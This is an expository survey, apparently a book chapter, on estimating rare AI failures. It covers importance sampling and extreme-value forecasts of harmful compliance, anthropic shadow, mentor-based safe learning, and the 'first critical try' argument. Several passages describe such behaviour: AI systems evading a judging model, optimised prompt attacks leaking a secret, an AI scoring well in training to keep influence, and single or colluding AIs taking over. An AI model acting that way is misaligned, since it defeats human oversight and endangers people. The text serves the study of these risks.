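A fault tree divides a disaster into component failures that engineers can measure separately. If three safeguards each fail once in 1,000 runs, independently of one another, all three fail together once in a billion runs. Independence is a strong assumption. If a power cut disables all three once in 10,000 runs, the true rate is at least 100,000 times higher. The tree also includes only the ways the disaster could happen that somebody thought of.

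### Making failures common on purpose

Importance weighting, which the hospital used to correct for an older population, can also correct for a shift that designers create deliberately. They alter a model so that it fails often, then weight each failure by how likely the original model was to produce the same output, relative to the altered one. If the altered model gives harmful answers 10 per cent of the time, and each is 1,000 times less likely under the original, the original's rate is one in 10,000. A sample of 500 answers from the altered model would contain about 50 failures, while 500 from the original would probably contain none.

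In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave models 313 harmful requests that used no special tricks to defeat their safeguards. One Llama model complied with 1.6 per cent of the requests when it gave its single most likely answer to each. When they drew 10,000 answers per request, 74 per cent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. They also altered models by adding a pattern to their internal activity that makes harmful answers more likely. Importance sampling with these altered models matched the estimates from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

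An estimate for one request may be a poor guide to similar ones. In one case, an ordinary rewording raised the chance of a harmful answer from less than one in a million to 19 per cent. The method also relies on another model to recognise harm, and Angell and colleagues note that a capable misaligned system could produce harm that the judging model misses.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, start from the observation that "zero is not a rate". They had trained a language model to write a security check safely, and 2,000 attempts typically contained no failures. Their method exaggerates the difference that the safety training made, but in reverse. If $p_M$ and $p_N$ are the probabilities of the next word fragment before and after the training, the amplified model uses

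$$p_\alpha \propto p_M\left(\frac{p_M}{p_N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Setting $\alpha$ to −1 gives the safer model, and setting it to 0 gives the earlier one. At $\alpha = 4.5$, the amplified model failed 124 times in 1,024 attempts. The researchers used the probabilities of those failing outputs to calculate how quickly the failure rate changes with $\alpha$, then extended a straight line on a logarithmic scale back to −1 to estimate the failure rate there. Across 41 tests, 37 estimates were within a factor of three of direct counts.

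They also applied importance sampling to the same amplified failures. It worked well when those failures resembled the safer model's own, but not when the amplified model failed in other ways. In one programming task with no overlap, importance sampling gave a rate about 77 times too low, while the straight line's estimate was only 31 per cent too high. The line also produced large errors, including one estimate about eight times too low. An auditor could not tell the degree of overlap in advance, because measuring it requires the laborious direct counts that the method is supposed to replace.

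Adversarial search looks for inputs that make a system fail, without necessarily estimating how often they occur. Uesato and colleagues used it in 2018 to study rare failures in autonomous driving. A successful search proves that a failure is possible, though the failure may be too rare to matter. If a search finds nothing, it may have covered the wrong inputs.

All these methods, except counting precursors and components, require the failure to occur during the test. That is acceptable when the failure is text that nobody acts on, but testing for a physical disaster requires a simulator that represents the disaster correctly.

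### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, offers a way to forecast failures without waiting for one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give each prompt a continuous measure of risk, the probability $p$ that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour. They convert it to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, and assume that among the riskiest prompts the logarithm of the share scoring above $\psi$ is a straight line:

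$$\ln \Pr(\text{score} > \psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. In effect, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts divides $-\ln p$ for the riskiest prompt by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one-in-a-thousand chance. The factor is 2, so the forecast chance is about 3 per cent for the riskiest of 10,000 prompts and 18 per cent for the riskiest of 100,000.

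To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts asking language models how to make each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, but some large misses raised the average error to a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of a factor of about 250. It underestimated the risk 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the extreme-value method.

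In their experiments, deployment was at most 1,000 times larger than the test, because they had to measure the true risks to check the forecasts. They expect the method to extend to billions of prompts, but they always drew the test prompts and later prompts from the same distribution and did not study what happens when users adapt to the model.

Later work has found weaknesses even without such adaptation. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the forecast to real user prompts marked as toxic, estimating the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested. They note that the forecast could be wrong if the line bends beyond the test data or if the test lacks a rare kind of prompt that causes the worst failures.

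A game in which a model has to keep a password secret demonstrated the second problem. About one prompt in 300 was an attack that the researchers had optimised against the model. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained no such attack, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. A line fitted to the ordinary prompts gave no information about the attacks.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its risk scores follow a predictable line. In the password game, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much rarer. They caution that a model trained against a risk score may lower the score without becoming safer, so they recommend checking the model with measurements not used in training.

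Angell and colleagues found that forecasts based on their own risk estimates were reliable for unseen prompts. But their deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as their test set, and both consisted of rewordings of the same requests.

### Forecasting an agent that optimises harder

A forecast fitted to an agent's past behaviour describes the options the agent tended to choose. If the developers then train the agent further or let it search more widely, it may choose options that were previously too rare to influence the forecast.

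A very small change in how a system is used can make extreme risk scores far more common. In a construction by Schwarzer and Niekum, risk scores at first follow an exponential tail. Then two in every billion uses are replaced by a much more dangerous kind. A score that used to occur once in 22 trillion uses now occurs about twice in a billion, although the KL divergence between the old and new distributions is less than one ten-millionth of a nat. Tests of overall similarity would probably miss such a change.

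Limiting the density ratio gives more protection. If no situation becomes more than 100 times as likely, designers who want a forecast for a billion uses can forecast for 100 billion instead. That forecast can still be wrong, but it accounts for the shift. But a KL penalty alone may not keep the ratio anywhere near that low.

Optimisation undermines fault trees as well. Suppose one plan in a billion would get past all three safeguards. An agent that picks a plan at random will almost never pick such a plan, but an agent that examines a billion plans has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one, and will use it if the proxy scores it highly. The search makes the safeguards fail together, even though their separate failure rates have not changed.

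Near misses lose their value as evidence if a new policy reaches disaster by a route that the old one never came close to. Importance sampling can still accurately estimate the current agent's risk of catastrophe, but the estimate has to be redone when the agent changes.

### The anthropic shadow

Some catastrophes raise a further problem, because nobody would be left to record them. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argued that this makes history look safer than it was. ("Anthropic" here refers to the conditions for human existence, not to the AI company.)

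Suppose 1,000 planets each have a 50 per cent chance of a huge volcanic eruption in a given period, and life survives an eruption 10 per cent of the time. On average, 500 planets have no eruption and 50 survive one, so only 50 of the 550 inhabited planets, or one in 11, have an eruption in their records. The true chance is 5.5 times as high. This ratio grows without limit as eruptions become deadlier. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have "no confidence" in estimates based on history for events that would certainly have killed everyone.

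People can only observe a past that they survived, which can bias their estimates of the risk from asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars. Evidence from elsewhere can reduce this bias. For example, astronomers can count exploding stars in other galaxies, including explosions that would have killed people on Earth if they had happened nearby.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but argues that it leaves out half the evidence. The survivors know both what their records contain and that life has survived. Suppose they look back over 11 periods and find one eruption. The table compares two possible values for the true chance of an eruption per period.

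| Evidence | Probability if the true chance is 1/2 | Probability if the true chance is 1/11 |
|---|---|---|
| Life survives all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% |
| Survivors find exactly one eruption | 39% | 10% |
| Both | 0.05% | 3.9% |

The second row shows the anthropic shadow. Among survivors, a single eruption favours the higher chance by a factor of about four. But survival favours the lower chance by a factor of 280, so the combined evidence favours the lower chance by a factor of 72, exactly as one head in 11 coin tosses would.

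The cancellation is general. Let $p$ be the chance of an eruption and $q$ the chance of surviving one. The probability of $k$ eruptions in $n$ periods, none of them fatal, is

$$\binom{n}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{n-k}\,q^k$$

The factor $q^k$ does not depend on $p$, so it does not affect which value of $p$ the evidence favours. The same product appears in the general model in *Anthropic Shadow*.

Thomas argues that Earth's survival is evidence of low risk, although survivorship bias seems to undermine that inference. If a researcher seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet, their long lives are little evidence that the diet is healthy, because he would have found ten such people anyway. Thomas replies that the conclusion depends on how the researcher chose them. If he had picked ten people on the diet at random when they were young, and all had lived to 100, that would be strong evidence.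 Thomas then imagines a Martian who studies Earth's geological record and whose existence never depended on Earth's survival. She can clearly count that survival as evidence of low risk. People on Earth have the same evidence, so they should draw the same conclusion.

One step is still open to dispute, because a fatal eruption changes how many people ever live, and on some theories that number affects what a person should infer from being alive now. Thomas answers that ordinary reasoning about chances should not depend on counting observers. Under one of these theories, the self-sampling assumption, people reason as if they were drawn at random from all observers. The essay *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* argues that this assumption does not support the shadow either. One of its examples of the shadow is the claim that surviving the Cold War without a nuclear war is not evidence of anything.

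Thomas's case is stronger because the shadow argument treats survival as already known, without accounting for how probable survival was at each level of risk.

### Two readings of a clean record

The dispute sometimes makes little practical difference. Physicists have considered whether empty space could collapse into a different state and destroy every planet nearby. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom avoided the anthropic shadow by using the Earth's late formation as evidence, and concluded with 95 per cent confidence that such events happen at most once in 2.5 billion years on average. Thomas counts the 13.7 billion years without one and applies the rule of three, which gives a limit of about once in 4.5 billion years.

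The gap is much larger for human extinction from natural causes. Our species has existed for about 200,000 years, so the rule of three puts the annual risk below about one in 67,000. This bound is valid on Thomas's view. But if a species needs 200,000 years to produce anyone who can study its past, then every species that reaches that point will find that it has survived that long, whatever the risk was. On the shadow view, its survival therefore puts no bound on the risk.

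On either view, there is no anthropic shadow for disasters that leave witnesses, such as an AI system that causes a thousand deaths. Ordinary survivorship bias can still occur if developers withdrew the systems that failed and the record covers only those still in use.

Even if Thomas is right, a short record is weak evidence. Ten years of advanced AI without human extinction would rule out only an annual risk above about 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. This assumes the risk was the same every year, but most of the record would come from systems weaker than those whose risk people want to estimate.

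## Can an agent learn safely when some mistakes are permanent?

Developers cannot work out the probability of a catastrophe from a record in which it never happened. An agent that learns by acting has the same difficulty with any action that nobody has tried. Suppose it must choose between two such actions, and nothing it has observed distinguishes them. One leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every later step, the other leads to a state that gives 0, and the agent can never leave either. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

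No learning method can solve this problem. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent picks the first action. Over 1,000 steps, its average loss compared with Heaven is about $1{,}000(1-p)$ if the first action leads to Heaven, and about $1{,}000p$ if the second one does. Whatever $p$ is, one of these losses is at least about 500. More computing power doesn't help, because the two possible worlds look identical until the agent has acted, and the action can't be undone. If the agent could also stay where it is for a reward of 0.5 per step, it could avoid Hell but would still lose 500.

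### How the usual guarantees avoid the problem

Many reinforcement learning proofs assume that the agent starts again after each run. If it has 1,000 runs of 100 steps, one wrong action can spoil at most 100 of its 100,000 steps. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) applies this idea to robots that can call a person to reset them, for instance after an arm has pushed an object out of reach. This approach works when a person can undo the damage.

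Other proofs assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it can always escape a bad state. In bandit problems, bounded rewards are enough, because they limit how much the agent can lose from one bad choice.

A less obvious way around the problem is to measure regret on the agent's own sequence of states. Once the agent is in Hell, every action gives 0, so no policy could do better from there. The agent therefore has no regret at any later step, although it has lost almost 1,000 compared with a run in Heaven. DAgger's proof uses this kind of regret.

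Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, showed that this standard can be a bad fit for a dangerous world. They studied agents that eventually act as well as possible from wherever they are, in any environment a computer could simulate. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, because it can never rule out that some neglected sequence of actions has become the best one. If near-maximal reward isn't available forever, then any event the agent could cause will, with probability 1, either happen or become permanently impossible for the agent to cause. If that event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or so incapacitated that it can no longer destroy itself.

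### Policy regret

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, proposed a measure that does count the effects of past actions. Let $f_t(x_1,\dots,x_t)$ be the loss in round $t$, which may depend on every action so far, and let $X_1, X_2, \dots$ be the actions that the agent takes. Standard regret compares the agent with a fixed action $y$ as follows:

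$$\max_y\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(X_1,\dots,X_t) - f_t(X_1,\dots,X_{t-1},y)\right]$$

The second term describes an impossible situation, in which the agent plays $y$ but the environment responds as if the agent had played its original actions. An agent can also lower its regret by making the alternatives worse. If some action gives every option the maximum loss in the next round, an agent that keeps repeating it has low regret but has learned nothing useful.

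Policy regret compares the agent's loss with what would have happened if it had played $y$ from the start:

$$\max_y\ \left(\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(X_1,\dots,X_t)\right] - \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(y,\dots,y)\right)$$

Suppose an agent has two actions. If it picks the wrong one in the first round, it loses 1 in every later round whatever it does. Otherwise it loses nothing. Its standard regret is zero in both cases. But any agent must pick one of the two actions first at least half the time, and in the environment where that action is wrong, the agent's expected policy regret over 1,000 rounds is about 500 or more. This is the Heaven or Hell example again, and Arora and colleagues concluded that no algorithm can guarantee low policy regret in general.

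They did find a solution for environments that respond only to the last $m$ actions. The agent repeats each action for a block of rounds and learns from the block's average loss, so it sees most of that action's delayed effects. An algorithm whose standard regret grows as $\sqrt{T}$ then has policy regret that grows as $T^{2/3}$. Over a million rounds, leaving out constants, that is 10,000 instead of 1,000. But the condition means that every mistake wears off after $m$ rounds, which excludes permanent ones. (Christiano's low-stakes argument also counts later effects, but assumes that no single decision has a large one.)

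### Asking before acting

Since trial and error cannot solve Heaven or Hell, the agent needs another source of information. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) lets the agent consult a mentor, who shows what they would do in the current situation. Unlike the learner in DAgger, this agent gets the answer before it acts.

Let $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ be the chance of avoiding catastrophe at step $t$, if the agent takes action $y_t$ in situation $x_t$ and no catastrophe has happened yet. The chance of surviving all $T$ steps is the product

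$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$$

Regret here is the mentor's chance of survival minus the agent's. Online learning usually aims for an average regret per step that shrinks towards zero, but this is far too weak to ensure survival. If the risk at each of $T$ steps is $1/\sqrt{T}$, the average risk shrinks as $T$ grows. But over 10,000 steps the risk is 1 per cent per step, and the chance of surviving them all is practically zero. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the agent's total regret to approach zero, along with the share of steps at which it asks for help, so that it becomes self-sufficient. The agent never observes $\mu_t$, since people can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how probable it was.

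The agent also needs some way to apply an answer to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalisation, meaning that an action the mentor chose in one situation is almost as safe as the mentor's own choice in a similar one. Write $\pi^m(x)$ for the mentor's action in situation $x$. For some constant $L$ and any two situations $x$ and $x'$,

$$\left|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\right| \le L\,\|x-x'\|$$

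Even this is not enough in general. Plaut and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, an agent either keeps asking its mentor for help at a constant rate or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor is perfectly safe.

Their proof represents each situation as a number between 0 and 1 and divides that range into many short sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky, and knowing the safe action in one section gives no information about the next. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps and 1,000 questions, with $L = 1$. The agent has to guess in at least 90 per cent of the sections, and half of its guesses are wrong. It makes about 450,000 wrong guesses, with an average risk of one in 40,000 each, so its chance of survival is about one in 77,000.

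### When a mentor is enough

The mentor's policy in that construction can be any pattern of safe actions across the sections, so an agent couldn't learn it even if there were no danger. For their positive result, Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and that this class is simple enough for ordinary online learning. For some classes, they also assume that the situations are not too concentrated in any small region.

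The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy. At random moments, it asks the mentor what to do and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the answer. At each step, the algorithm proposes an action, and the agent checks whether the current situation is close to an earlier one in which the mentor chose that action. If it isn't, the agent asks for help.

The random questions limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the similarity check limits how dangerous each one can be. If the agent makes 50 mistakes, each within a distance of 0.001 of a relevant answer, then with $L = 1$ they add at most 5 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. As the number of steps grows, the algorithm reduces the allowed distance quickly enough for the total added risk to approach zero.

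This result requires local generalisation. Suppose a mentor takes an unusual action in one of 10,000 sections, and a mistake there is fatal. An agent that asks about 1,000 sections has a 90 per cent chance of missing that section, even though the mentor's policy is very simple.

### From survival to high reward

An agent can be safe but useless, for example if it never acts. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends the guarantee to reward. It measures regret by running the mentor and the agent separately from the same starting state, so an agent that enters Hell while the mentor reaches Heaven has a regret of $T-1$. The proof consists of three reductions, each of which turns a solution to an easier problem into a solution to a harder one.

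1. Start with any algorithm that learns well when it sees the correct action at every step. Let it learn only from a random share of the steps, those at which the agent asks. It makes more mistakes, but their number is still limited.
2. Add the similarity check, so that the agent asks for help in unfamiliar situations. The algorithm now avoids catastrophe almost as well as the mentor.
3. Show that the same algorithm, unchanged, also earns almost as much reward as the mentor.

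To prove the third step, Plaut and colleagues split the regret into two parts. Action-based regret arises when the agent chooses worse actions than the mentor would have in the same states. State-based regret arises when the agent's actions lead it into worse states than the mentor would have reached. Measuring regret on the agent's own states leaves out this second part.

The proof bounds state-based regret by defining "catastrophe" as a move into worse states. This definition can be chosen afterwards because the agent never observes $\mu_t$, so it behaves the same way under every definition that satisfies local generalisation, and the safety guarantee covers them all at once. If total regret in the safety problem is at most $\rho$, the agent's total reward is at most $(T+1)\rho$ below the mentor's. With $\rho = 0.001$ and 10,000 steps, that shortfall is at most about 10 out of a possible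 10,000.

This resembles the bound for imitation learners, except that the similarity check makes wrong actions less harmful as the horizon grows.

### Two Bayesian approaches

Two earlier papers also use a mentor, but their agents decide when to ask using a probability for each hypothesis about the world. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) assumes a finite list of hypotheses, one of which is true, and a finite number of states. The mentor must never enter a trap and must have at least a small chance of taking the best action in every state. From time to time, the agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probabilities, and follows the best plan for it. The agent takes an action only if the mentor might take that action under every hypothesis the agent still considers plausible. Otherwise, it lets the mentor act.

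This agent can greatly outperform its adviser. If there are no traps, it learns to act almost optimally even when the adviser acts at random. Making the planning horizon 16 times longer halves Kosoy's bound on the average loss per step and only about doubles the bound on the number of times the adviser has to act. But both bounds grow quickly with the number of hypotheses, and are more than 30 times as large with 100 hypotheses as with 10.

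Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, allow infinitely many hypotheses, such as every world that a computer program could simulate. Their agent keeps the most probable world-models until their total probability reaches a threshold $\beta$, such as 95 per cent. It then chooses the policy with the best worst case across those models. It defers to the mentor with a probability that depends on how much better the mentor might do, and always defers if every policy has a worst-case value of zero.

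Cohen and Hutter proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause an event that has no precedent. The designers don't have to describe the event in advance. For any event, such as a particular disaster, there is a world-model that matches the true world exactly until the event happens and then gives zero reward forever. Until the event happens, every observation fits this model as well as it fits the true one. If $\beta$ is high enough, the model stays in the agent's set, so the worst-case value of causing the event is zero.

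The necessary pessimism can be extreme. Suppose the agent initially gives the true world a 10 per cent probability, and the model with the disaster is 1,000 times less probable. To keep the chance of causing the disaster below 1 per cent, the theorem requires a $\beta$ of at least 99.9999 per cent. Letting the mentor act for a while first can raise the 10 per cent, but it doesn't change the ratio of 1,000. The theorem also applies to good events, so such an agent has no reason to achieve anything its mentor hasn't already achieved.

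| | Kosoy | Cohen and Hutter | Plaut and colleagues (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent starts with | A short list of hypotheses that includes the truth | A possibly infinite set of world-models and mentor policies that includes the truth | A class of policies that includes the mentor's, and a measure of similarity |
| What the mentor must do | Avoid every trap and sometimes take the best action | Avoid the disaster in question | Follow a fixed policy in the class |
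| Reward | Approaches the best possible | Eventually at least the mentor's, from the agent's current position | Approaches the mentor's, from the same start |
| Main limitation | Finite hypotheses and states | Too much computation, and no rate of learning | Cost grows steeply with dimension |

Cohen and Hutter's reward guarantee starts from the agent's current state, so an agent already in Hell could satisfy it. Their agent's safety comes instead from the theorem about precedents.

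### Does the mentor know the safe action?

Every guarantee in the table depends on the mentor. Asking for help won't work if the mentor doesn't know which action leads to Heaven either. In Plaut and colleagues' results, the agent becomes almost as safe as the mentor, so if the mentor has a 40 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the agent may too. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better to avoid applications where no mentor is almost always safe.

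Kosoy's adviser has to act safely in every state, including states that only the agent would reach. A surgeon who never makes a certain kind of cut, for example, may not know how to repair one. All three papers also assume that the mentor can act before the situation changes, which is more realistic for a doctor reading scans than for a backup driver at high speed.

The mentors in these papers choose actions themselves, which is easier than approving the agent's plans. Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor who watches and intervenes may fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even one the mentor would never have taken. Raters who approved confident reports because they could not check them had a similar problem.

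### Can the agent tell when it should ask?

The similarity check fails if the agent measures similarity badly. In an example from Plaut and colleagues, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry a similar risk of cancer. But if the risk jumped at 3 mm, a measure based on size alone would treat two very different cases as almost the same. The agent needs accurate distances to earlier cases, though it doesn't need to know $L$ or the full description of each situation. Plaut and colleagues compare having these distances to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built. The robot networks that agreed on a slippery floor show how a detector can miss the change that matters.

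Even with perfect distances, the agent may have to ask about an enormous number of situations. If $n$ numbers describe each situation, the bound in the 2025 paper lets the number of questions grow as

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

and the bound on regret has the same exponent. The table leaves out constants and shows how quickly this becomes impractical.

| Numbers describing each situation ($n$) | Share of a million steps at which the agent asks | Steps before the share falls to 10% |
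|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10 thousand |
| 2 | 10% | 1 million |
| 5 | 32% | 1 trillion |
| 10 | 53% | $10^{22}$ |
| 100 | 93% | $10^{202}$ |

A camera image contains far more than 100 numbers, although a good summary of it might need fewer. Plaut and colleagues suggest giving the agent a set of recorded examples at the start, so it does not have to learn everything by asking. They say the current algorithm is not ready for practical use.

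### Declining to act

Human mentors may also be too scarce to supervise every AI system. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with an option to do nothing. In each round, the agent either abstains, which is always worth 0, or follows an existing policy, which is worth at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy works well in one familiar situation, and its value changes at a limited rate as situations become less familiar.

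An agent that starts by trying the policy regardless of the situation can have an infinite expected loss if extremely unfamiliar situations are common enough. But if every situation is very unfamiliar, even a cautious agent cannot safely find out whether the policy works, and no algorithm can guarantee that its average regret will approach zero.

Liaw and Plaut's algorithm tries the policy only within a certain distance of the familiar situation. It divides this region into small cells and stops using the policy in any cell where the results show it does harm. The distance grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so it is about 14 for a million rounds. Mistakes inside the region can be harmful, but the harm is limited, and the average regret approaches zero. As with asking for help, learning becomes very slow when many numbers describe each situation.

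The method requires that doing nothing is safe, which isn't true of a surgical robot halfway through an operation. The proof also assumes that situations arrive independently from a fixed distribution, so it does not cover an agent whose actions change which situations it faces next.

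## Does advanced AI have to work on the first critical try?

An agent can avoid disaster by asking for help only if a mentor knows the safe action, and by declining to act only if doing nothing is harmless. One of the main arguments for catastrophic risk from AI concerns systems for which neither condition may hold. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave an influential version in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, published by MIRI, the research institute he co-founded. He and Nate Soares made the case to a general audience in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Put in terms of proxies and tests, the argument is:

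1. A capable agent will reach situations unlike any in which its developers tested it.
2. In those situations, its optimisation will favour actions that its proxy overrates.
3. Some of the resulting outcomes will be irreversible.
4. The agent therefore has to be safe the first time it reaches such a situation, although nobody has tested it there.

Yudkowsky uses "first critical try" to mean the first time an AI operates at a level of intelligence where an unaligned system would kill everyone. Developers can't make an AI safe at that level by letting it act and correcting its mistakes, because they wouldn't survive the mistakes. They have to train it under safe conditions and rely on its good behaviour carrying over to dangerous ones. Yudkowsky thinks this is possible in principle, and he expects that people would work out how to do it if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries.

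### No guarantee is not the same as likely failure

The requirement in step 4 follows from irreversibility alone, which isn't alarming by itself. Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, points out that a sip from a new bottle of water is also a critical try, since a drinker killed by poison can't learn from the mistake. People don't worry about it, because poison is so unlikely. Steps 1 and 2 therefore have to show that failure is likely.

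The theorems do not show that advanced AI has to work on the first critical try. The Heaven or Hell problem proves that no method can guarantee a good outcome when nothing the agent has observed distinguishes a safe action from a fatal one. The lower bounds for reward models and imitation learners similarly show that every algorithm does badly in at least one world. None of these results gives the probability of such a world.

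Suppose 1,000 equally likely worlds are consistent with all of a developer's test results. The tests can't guarantee safety whether the system causes a disaster in one of those worlds or in 999, but the risk is 0.1 per cent in the first case and 99.9 per cent in the second. The same theorem covers both cases, so deciding which is closer to the truth requires evidence about how AI systems behave in new situations, which is what most of the disagreement is about.

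A low risk per try can add up. Carlsmith notes that more critical tries may follow the first, for example when developers build a more powerful system, and that people may not know when one is happening. If each of 20 tries has a 98 per cent chance of success, the chance that all 20 succeed is 67 per cent.

### How large is the jump?

Paul Christiano (2022) denies in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that AI has to make a drastic leap from safe to dangerous conditions. Developers keep training systems as they gradually become more capable, so each version is similar to the one before.

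To see why this could help, suppose no situation is more than twice as common for a new version as for the previous one. After 10,000 clean runs of the old version, the rule of three puts its failure rate below 0.03 per cent, so the new version's rate is below 0.06 per cent. If the developers test every version afresh, these factors of two don't compound. If they jumped ten versions ahead without testing the ones in between, the factor could be 1,024 and the bound would rise to about 31 per cent.

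Broad training data can also narrow the gap, because it leaves fewer situations that are new to the system. For imitation learners, a wide enough range of recorded states keeps errors from growing exponentially. Christiano expects early powerful systems to learn from many small tasks with quick feedback, then combine those skills in large projects.

Broad data will not remove every surprise. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that any finite dataset fits far more wrong rules than right ones. For example, a model may learn to recognise insects partly by the leaves behind them and then fail when the background changes. They expect such failures to persist as datasets grow. Their argument is a reason to expect some failures, but it doesn't show how common or serious they will be.

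Yudkowsky's more specific objection to gradual training is that an AI has a real option to overpower its developers only once it is capable enough to succeed, so no earlier version can have faced that option. The limit of "twice as common" can't be applied here because the old frequency is zero. The hospital had the same problem when its records contained no older patients. Developers can simulate the option, but a capable system may recognise the simulation.

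Yudkowsky also expects fast gains in capability to break many safeguards at once. He compares this to human evolution, which selected people for having children but eventually produced a species that invented contraception. Christiano thinks this analogy is weak because developers can deliberately shape what they train. He prefers the analogy of animal breeding, and thinks people bred for friendliness would quite likely be friendly across the present range of human abilities.

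Gradual progress can still be fast. Christiano agreed in 2022 that AI might go from having a large impact to transforming the world beyond recognition within years, possibly months. Small steps help only if people have time to test and correct the system between them.

### Where does the proxy start to do harm?

Step 2 claims that optimisation favours the proxy's errors. Maier and colleagues add that nobody can tell in advance how much optimisation is too much. Write $M$ for the proxy score of a trained model and $G$ for its value on the true objective. Consider only the models in the top share $\alpha$ by proxy score, which are those scoring at least $q_\alpha$, and measure how closely the two quantities are related among them:

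$$\rho_\alpha = \operatorname{corr}(M, G \mid M \ge q_\alpha)$$

Stronger optimisation corresponds to a smaller $\alpha$. El-Mhamdi and co-authors had proved, for particular families of distributions, that the outcome depends on the tails of $G$ and of the error $M - G$. If $G$ has the heavier tail, optimising the proxy remains useful. As the error's tail becomes heavier, the correlation falls towards zero and can then turn negative, in which case further optimisation makes the true objective worse.

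Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can write down the true objective for a general-purpose AI, so nobody can know the error's tail or locate the breaking point beforehand. They call the harmful case a "plausible default" because the error can grow in any of the many respects the proxy leaves out. They conclude that developers need to limit optimisation, either by stopping early with a safety margin or by restricting the model's capacity.

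The claim about the breaking point is partly right, as the proxy $x$ for the objective $x - x^2/100$ shows. The true objective starts to fall at $x = 50$. If the designers knew that it had the form $x - x^2/k$, they could estimate $k$ from tests between 0 and 5 and calculate the breaking point, $k/2$. But an objective that follows the same curve up to 20 and then falls sharply would fit those tests equally well, so the designers can locate the breaking point from the tests only if they assume something about the shape of the curve.

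The "plausible default" is a judgement rather than a theorem. Kwa and colleagues found mostly light-tailed scores in the reward models they examined, and with a good reward model, searching through thousands of answers still improved accuracy on school mathematics. Designers who can't write down the true objective can often still measure it on examples and see when it starts to fall. They find the breaking point only by passing it, which is acceptable if they can undo the damage. The difficulty of locating it in advance therefore matters most when the damage is permanent.

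The same difficulty affects the proposed remedy. A limit may reduce the risk, but nobody can certify that a system is safe without locating the breaking point and confirming that the limit stops short of it.

A trained agent might also not be trying to maximise its proxy. Yudkowsky and Christiano agree that training an AI on a reward does not generally make it want that reward. This does not reassure Christiano, because a sufficiently capable AI with almost any goal could score well in training to keep its influence. He also doubts that any reward function would be safe for an arbitrarily capable AI to optimise as hard as possible. He is most hopeful about reward functions that improve alongside the agent.

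### Could people recover from a failure?

Carlsmith defines the first critical try by power rather than intelligence, as the first point at which an AI, or a group of AIs, would succeed if it tried to take over the world. From then on, safety depends on what the AIs choose to do, because people can no longer stop them. He distinguishes four ways AIs could reach this point.

| Who could take over | What failure requires | Can people avoid the situation? |
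|---|---|---|
| One AI acting alone | That AI tries | Yes, if the rest of the world stays powerful enough |
| Several AIs acting together | All of them try, and they can coordinate | Harder, because people may need some AIs to restrain others |
| Many AIs acting separately within a short period | Their attempts roughly coincide, for example during a war | Harder still, because cutting off communication between them is not enough |
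| Many AIs acting separately over a long period | People fail to correct one attempt before the next | Easier than with a short period, because there is more time to respond |

Carlsmith thinks people should try to ensure that no single AI can ever take over. If a takeover required ten AIs, and each independently had a 5 per cent chance of joining in, the chance of all ten doing so would be about one in 10 trillion. If they were copies of one model with the same flaw, that chance could be close to 5 per cent.

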